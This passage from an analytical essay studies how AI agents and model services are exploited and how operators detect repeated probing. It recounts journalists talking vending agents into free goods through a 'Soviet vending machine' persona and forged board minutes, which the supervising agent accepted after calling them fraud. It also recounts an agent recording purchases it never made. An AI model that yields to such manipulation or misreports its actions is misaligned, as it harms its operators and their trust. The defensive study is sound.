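Anthropic considers the fixed procedure one of the most effective changes. But it kept adjusting the set-up, so the results do not show how much each change contributed. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which made Claudius's job easier.

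The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, acted as the shop's chief executive. It rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds and credits cost the shop the whole price of an item, while discounts cost it only part. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of Seymour rather than because of it. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so Seymour's approval added little to Claudius's judgement.

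An employee exposed one of those blind spots by asking to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour had found wholesale prices of 50 to 80 cents a pound and proposed locking in 65 cents for 400 pounds. The employee would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If the price was then above 65 cents, the shop would pay the employee the difference, and if it was below, the employee would pay the shop. At a January price of 80 cents, the shop would have owed $60.

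The employee had chosen the product, the date and the side of the bet, and could have known something about the onion market. Seymour still offered the middle of the price range, with no spread to cover that risk. Neither agent objected to the terms, and they dropped the plan only when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Past records would not have helped much, because the contract would have produced a single result in January, too little to tell an informed customer from a lucky one. The shop therefore had to protect itself through the price.

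Other employees tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price. Comparing the quote with an outside price would catch this on the first order. Claudius also accepted claims about other people without evidence. One employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for a certain name for the new chief executive, and Claudius accepted this. It eventually announced that a staff member had become the shop's actual chief executive, and the project's organisers had to step in.

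The customers in these trials were unusual. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven agent-run vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies and related firms (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). The people there understand language models and enjoy testing them, so an ordinary shop would probably have fewer customers like them. But they made their attempts to exploit the agents in company chat, often as a joke, while someone who exploited agents for a living would try harder to stay unnoticed.

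### Seventy journalists and a vending machine

The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a three-week trial of both versions of Claudius in the paper's newsroom. The trial began in mid-November 2025, and the agent started with $1,000.

The first version of Claudius, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, was strict while only a handful of journalists could write to it, and refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a two-hour period when everything would be free. A second journalist cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Claudius also approved purchases of a PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them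 away.

By then the shop had lost more than $1,000. The headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars, and the paper's return of the PlayStation may explain part of the difference. In this version, the journalist writing the story had to approve every purchase, but had little reason to protect the shop's profits.

The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour Cash in charge. At first it refused price cuts and special orders. The reporter who had sent the 140 messages then posted forged company documents, including board minutes that suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour that this looked like fraud. Seymour replied that one of four named colleagues had to confirm the meeting. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the documents anyway, and everything was free again.

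The agents had therefore recognised the deception and chosen a sensible check, but they did not stick to it. In their experiments, Cosentino et al. and Sarker et al. found the same gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. Ordinary code could have enforced the check by locking the prices until one of the four people confirmed.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals and rules as its context window filled up. They also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic offers the public.

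The first item sold for nothing was enough to show a loss, but an operator could have seen a warning sign before any goods left the machine by counting each person's Slack messages. One reporter had sent more than 140 before Claudius announced the free period.

### Charging for each attempt

The reporter sent those 140 messages for free, but players in the 2024 Freysa game had to pay for each message they sent to persuade an AI agent to release the funds it held. The fee rose as the game went on, and one player eventually succeeded.

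Everyone who wrote to the agent in this game was openly after the money, so it had no hidden exploiter to detect. Past attempts could not have revealed a pattern of losses, because the first loss ended the game. The fee, rather than detection, limited how many attempts were worth making.

Suppose each message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $20,000, so it is worth $20 to the sender. If the fee starts at $1 and rises by 2 percent after every message, it reaches $20 after about 151 messages. The chance that someone has won by then is 14 percent. If messages were free and people sent 1,000 of them, the chance would be 63 percent.

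The 151 messages bring in at most about $940 in fees, though, which does not cover the expected payout of about $2,800. If the operator adds the fees to the prize, each failed message also makes the next one more attractive.

A shop could charge for each message, starting with a fee small enough for ordinary customers to ignore. If the first message cost 10 cents and each further message from the same person cost 5 percent more than the last, ten messages would cost $1.26 and 140 would cost about $1,850. But 14 colleagues who sent ten messages each would pay less than $18 in total. A single fee that rose with everyone's messages would prevent this, though honest customers would also pay the higher fee. After those 140 messages, the next person to ask a question would pay about $93.

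### Trials with newer models

Later agents have resisted some of the same tricks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports a trial in which about 25 journalists at the magazine Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. One editor forged a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior colleagues and told Vendo to treat the request as official, but Vendo rejected it. That is a better result than Seymour's, but a single refusal does not show how Vendo would have responded to repeated attempts.

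Vendo had more trouble with its own records. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. Anyone checking those records for exploitation would have started from false data.

Another Andon Labs agent, which runs on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month the agent had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken in $5,700 in sales. Some of the money went on set-up costs, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of workers, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee explained that the agent forgets its past orders once they drop out of its context window. An agent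 with that problem would also forget its past deals with a customer.

The strongest models have had too few customers for a real test. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 online businesses that AI agents invented and ran, each of which lost between $18 and $503. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five of them from 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business. The businesses made 12 sales in total, and none made more than four. Even if one customer had made four purchases from the same business and come out ahead every time, the sequential test for an exploiter who wins 80 percent of deals would have reached a ratio of 6.6, far below 1,000.

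### How much an agent has to remember

An agent that can consult only its recent history may never detect slow exploitation. Suppose a shop has 70 regular customers who each buy one item a day, and the agent's context window holds the last 500 sales, or about seven per customer. A purchase counts as a win for the customer if the price is below what others typically pay for the same item, which should happen about half the time. In the test for an 80 percent win rate, seven wins in a row raise the likelihood ratio only to 27, so the agent would not reach the threshold of 1,000 however long the exploitation lasted.

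The sequential test requires only one running total per customer, or 70 numbers for this shop. A program can update these totals after each sale and store them outside the model, so the agent does not need a longer context window to solve this. The customer records in the second phase of Project Vend could have held such totals, though Anthropic does not report that Claudius used the records to spot customers who repeatedly gained at the shop's expense.

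Vendo's false notes are a reason to have ordinary software take prices and costs directly from the checkout and the suppliers' bills, so that customers cannot change the totals by talking to the agent. Keeping one total per person is easy in an office, where everyone writes from a work account, but harder in an online shop.

Software also has to check the totals, because an agent may not look at them. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder. If the sequential test assumes that a reliable worker is late for 10 percent of shifts and an unreliable one for half, it would have raised an alarm after about seven shifts at this worker's rate.

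## Detecting repeated probing of deployed AI models

A person who wants forbidden help from an AI model may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past a filter, the chance of at least one success is about 40 percent after 50 attempts and 95 percent after 300. An operator who judged each request alone would see a filter that works 99 percent of the time and would have no reason to connect the attempts.

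Real probers can do better than this because each refusal reveals something about what the filter blocks. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) reports that attackers who never adjusted to the service's answers succeeded 47.2 percent of the time, compared with 99.4 percent for attackers who learned only from whether the service had allowed or blocked each request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a real case in which a rival AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to find out which would get past a safeguard. The great majority failed, but the lab built a larger campaign on those that worked.

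### Comparing each request with earlier ones

Detection across requests began with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can make such a program mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker who can't see the program's inner workings usually needs thousands of attempts to find the right change, and many of the pictures submitted are nearly identical. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for these near-copies instead of judging each picture alone. Researchers call a defence "stateful" if it keeps a record of past requests.

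Their detector stores each user's recent pictures as lists of numbers, computed so that pictures that look alike have similar numbers. For each new picture, it finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector reports an attack. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1 percent of ordinary pictures.

The two attacks tested still succeeded every time, but one set off an average of 288 detections and the other 6,377. If the operator cancels an account at each detection, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one altered picture. Both attacks set off about one detection for every 51 pictures submitted. That is close to the highest rate possible, because the detector needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison and clears its record after each detection.

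A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is still high for a service that cancels accounts. An honest user who sent 1,000 pictures would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. They also set the threshold using a random stream of pictures, so a user who photographs the same object many times would probably set off more alarms.

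*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each picture with all those the service has recently received, from any account. It converts short stretches of the picture into codes and keeps 50 of them as a fingerprint. If two fingerprints share more than a set number of codes, it treats the pictures as part of an attack. It detected all five attacks tested, in most cases within two to six pictures.

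It also flagged more than 90 percent of the pictures in four of the five attacks, compared with under 2 percent for the 2019 detector, which can flag at most about one picture in 51. The operator could therefore stop the attacks by rejecting flagged pictures, without banning anyone. Li and colleagues preferred this because a false alarm then blocks one of an honest user's pictures instead of closing their account. A stricter matching threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive formal limits on how many attacks such a defence can detect at a given false-alarm rate.

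### Keeping a record of each user's requests

Similarity between requests is a weaker clue in text than in images, because an altered picture has to stay close to the original, while two text requests with the same purpose may have few words in common. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (November 2026) found that attackers can also adapt to defences that group similar requests.

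*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) instead tested a record of each user's requests. It studied harmful tasks in biology and computer security that a user could split into several harmless-looking requests. Its accuracy score is the same one used for the currency broker's neural network, and guessing scores 50 percent on it.

Llama Guard, a ready-made safety filter, scored 60 percent when it judged these requests one at a time. Training it on examples of such requests raised the score to 76 percent. The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a language model read them together.

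| Model reading the requests | Requests judged singly | Record of each user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, with extra training | 76% | 79% |
| Llama-3-70B, a larger model from 2024 | 71% | 86% |

The record helped the larger model much more, probably because it was better at recognising how the requests were related. Newer models may do even better. But Brown and colleagues found that an attacker who adapts to the defence can still sharply increase false alarms with every model they tried.

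Even a detector that scores 86 percent would produce mostly false alarms if harmful users are rare. If the suspicion scores of harmful and honest users follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 21 percent of harmful users when set to flag 1 percent of honest ones. Among a million accounts, 100 of them harmful, it would catch about 21 harmful users and flag about 10,000 honest ones.

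### How many flags are enough

An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags before acting on an account. Suppose one account in 10,000 is probing, and a filter flags 30 percent of requests from probing accounts and 1 percent of requests from honest ones. Each flag multiplies the odds that an account is probing by 0.30/0.01, or 30. Each unflagged request multiplies them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71.

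An account with two flags in five requests has odds of 30² × 0.707³ = 318 to 9,999, or a probability of about 3 percent. With three flags, the odds are 30³ × 0.707² = 13,500 to 9,999, or about 57 percent. The table shows what an operator with a million accounts would see, on average, after five requests from each.

| Flags in five requests | Probing accounts | Honest accounts | Chance that the account is probing |
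|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 950,900 | 0.002% |
| 1 | 36 | 48,000 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 31 | 970 | 3% |
| 3 | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| 4 or 5 | 3 | 0.05 | 98% |

The best response depends on how many flags an account has. If a human review costs $10, reviewing every account with three flags costs about $17 for each prober found. That rises to about $320 for accounts with two flags and over $13,000 for accounts with one. Suspending every account with three flags would shut out ten honest users along with 13 probers.

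A rule that requires at least three flags in five requests would catch only 16 of the 100 probers. Waiting for 20 requests and requiring five flags would catch about 76 probers and only one or two honest users. But if each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a prober who makes 20 attempts has an 18 percent chance of succeeding by then.

The alarm line of 1,000 used in earlier examples would also be too low. A prober would reach it after about nine requests on average, but probers are so rare that an account with a ratio of 1,000 has only a 9 percent chance of being a prober. A ratio of one million would raise that chance to 99 percent, and a prober would take about 18 requests to reach it.

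### When honest users' flags share a cause

These calculations assume that the filter flags honest requests at random. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the million accounts belong to security professionals, and the filter flags 30 percent of their requests because security professionals ask about the same things as attackers. The filter still flags 1 percent of other honest requests.

The accounts with three flags in five requests would now include 13 probers, 132 security professionals and ten other honest users. Adding the professionals lowers the chance that such an account is probing from 57 to 8.5 percent. For accounts with four or five flags, the chance falls from 98 to 9 percent. Waiting for more requests or more flags can't raise it above 100 in 1,100, or about 9 percent, because the 100 probers and the 1,000 professionals have the same flag rate.

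The operator could easily miss this problem. The average false-alarm rate across all honest requests would rise only from 1 to 1.03 percent.

Flags within one conversation can also share a cause, like the parts of a split order. If a student asks five questions about the same computer virus and the filter flags three because they name it, those three flags should count as roughly one, so the chance of probing would be only 0.3 percent.

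In July 2026 Anthropic listed the security requests it blocks on Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models. Many of the high-risk requests, such as testing whether a network can be broken into, are also part of security professionals' daily work. Anthropic explains that who is doing the work, and with whose permission, distinguishes legitimate work from an attack.

The operator therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation. If it verified 900 of the 1,000 professionals and judged them separately, the maximum chance that a remaining account with many flags is probing would rise from 9 to 50 percent. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* likewise concludes that a service cannot both keep false blocks rare and protect strongly against repeated attempts without an independent signal or control, such as a reliable way to link accounts.

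### Linked accounts that copy a model

The largest published cases of account-level detection involve distillation, training one model on another's answers. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids others from distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

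The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would not stand out on a service that businesses use. The requests also looked ordinary, such as Anthropic's example of a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The campaign became visible only when variations of one request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and had synchronised traffic.

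Later campaigns were larger. In September 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, a Chinese technology company. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts and act against all its accounts together, instead of one by one.

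Only Anthropic can see the traffic, so outsiders cannot check these figures, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But OpenAI made a similar complaint to a congressional committee, according to Just Security, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

An account may also have more than one user. Anthropic investigated an account used to draft a grant application for sensitive virus research and found that it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Flags on one customer's requests would have counted against all the others, and the others' ordinary requests would have made the account's share of flagged requests smaller than that customer's own.

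Published cases give an incomplete picture of misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but included only accounts with enough detail for a full assessment. The sample probably overrepresents long campaigns relative to accounts that Anthropic banned after a few requests.

### Where the comparison with markets fails

For an AI model that answers requests, the closest equivalent to widening a bid-ask spread is what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The filter deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

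Safeguards against misuse can also restrict many honest users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, because misuse could be catastrophic. After Anthropic retrained the filter, the number of biology questions it redirected fell by about 85 percent in tests. Honest users had therefore been sent to the weaker model partly because the filter was inaccurate, as well as because the subject was dangerous.

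In markets, the agent can also learn from many small losses. A market maker can lose on 36 deals with an exploiter, detect the pattern and still earn the money back. For an AI model, the first successful request for forbidden help may cause more harm than all the others combined, and the operator may never hear of it. The operator therefore has to count attempts, including failed ones. This gives it an advantage over the market maker, because a failed attempt provides evidence but does almost no harm. Distillation is closer to the market case, because each answer adds a little to the loss, so stopping a campaign halfway prevents much of the damage.

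Unlike an informed trader, whose orders reveal information to the market maker, a prober starts with little knowledge of the filter and learns about it from the model's answers. The traders who exploited Timber Hill's program were more like probers, because they worked out its rule by trading against it. But they risked money on each trade, while a refused request usually costs a prober little or nothing. The Freysa game was an exception because it charged for every message.

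In Aumann's repeated games, the informed player sometimes does best by hiding what it knows. Here the informed player is the operator, who knows what the filter blocks. Chen and colleagues suggest that, after detecting an attack, the operator wait for a random number of further requests before suspending the account, so that the attacker can't tell which request was detected. This delay gives the attacker extra attempts. Li and colleagues considered sending detected attackers misleading answers, but noted that this takes much more computation and may accidentally give an attacker a correct answer.

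Secrecy can also be unfair to honest users, who need to know when they have received a worse answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to tell people when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns. Such notices let honest users rephrase a question or appeal, but probers also learn from them.

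### Which responses carry over, and their cost to honest users

Several of the market maker's other defences still work against probing. Most of them, like quote fading, limit what the operator offers when it suspects probing.

Delaying an answer gives the operator time to examine it before the user sees it. OpenAI runs slower safety checks when an account has recently sent many requests about computer security or biology that its systems flag as risky. The checks can apply to every request from the account, including unrelated ones, until its recent activity returns to normal, so a security professional may have to wait longer for help with an email. But the delay is temporary, which makes it a suitable response to weak evidence, such as two flagged requests out of five.

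Limiting what a suspicious user can get is like a market maker offering smaller trades. Passing a risky question to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, reduces both the harm a prober can do and the help an honest user receives. OpenAI lets users who don't want to wait for its extra checks choose a faster but less capable model. Limiting the number of requests would slow a prober's learning, but it would also restrict businesses that have legitimate reasons to send thousands.

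Human reviewers can consider context that a filter misses, but they have to read the user's conversations. OpenAI has agreed not to keep some business customers' data. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that, for these customers, the company blocks individual suspicious requests in addition to limiting accounts. Customers who want more privacy may therefore have more requests blocked.

Suspension is the most disruptive response. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can withdraw access to its most capable security models for seven days, and users can appeal during that time. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may flag legitimate security work. If a business identifies each of its users to OpenAI, OpenAI can suspend one person after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation.

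Thresholds also need to allow for an organisation's size. With the filter in the earlier example, a business with 1,000 honest users who each sent five requests would collect about 50 flags by chance, so a limit of three flags per account would shut the business out almost immediately.

Published appeals give only a rough idea of how often suspensions are wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that between July and December 2025 the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and granted 1,700 of them, or about 3.3 percent. If the same share of all bans were mistaken, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 47,000 accounts. The true number could be much lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, or higher if reviewers rejected valid appeals. The figures also cover bans for every kind of violation, so they do not show how accurately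 Anthropic detects probing.

Verification reduces the burden of all these responses on users who can prove who they are. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a verification scheme for security work. Approved users get fewer refusals for tasks such as finding software flaws and analysing malicious programs, though OpenAI still blocks requests for help with stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. Individuals need a paid plan, stricter account security and a physical security key. An honest researcher who cannot meet these conditions remains unverified, so flags from their security work still look like probing.
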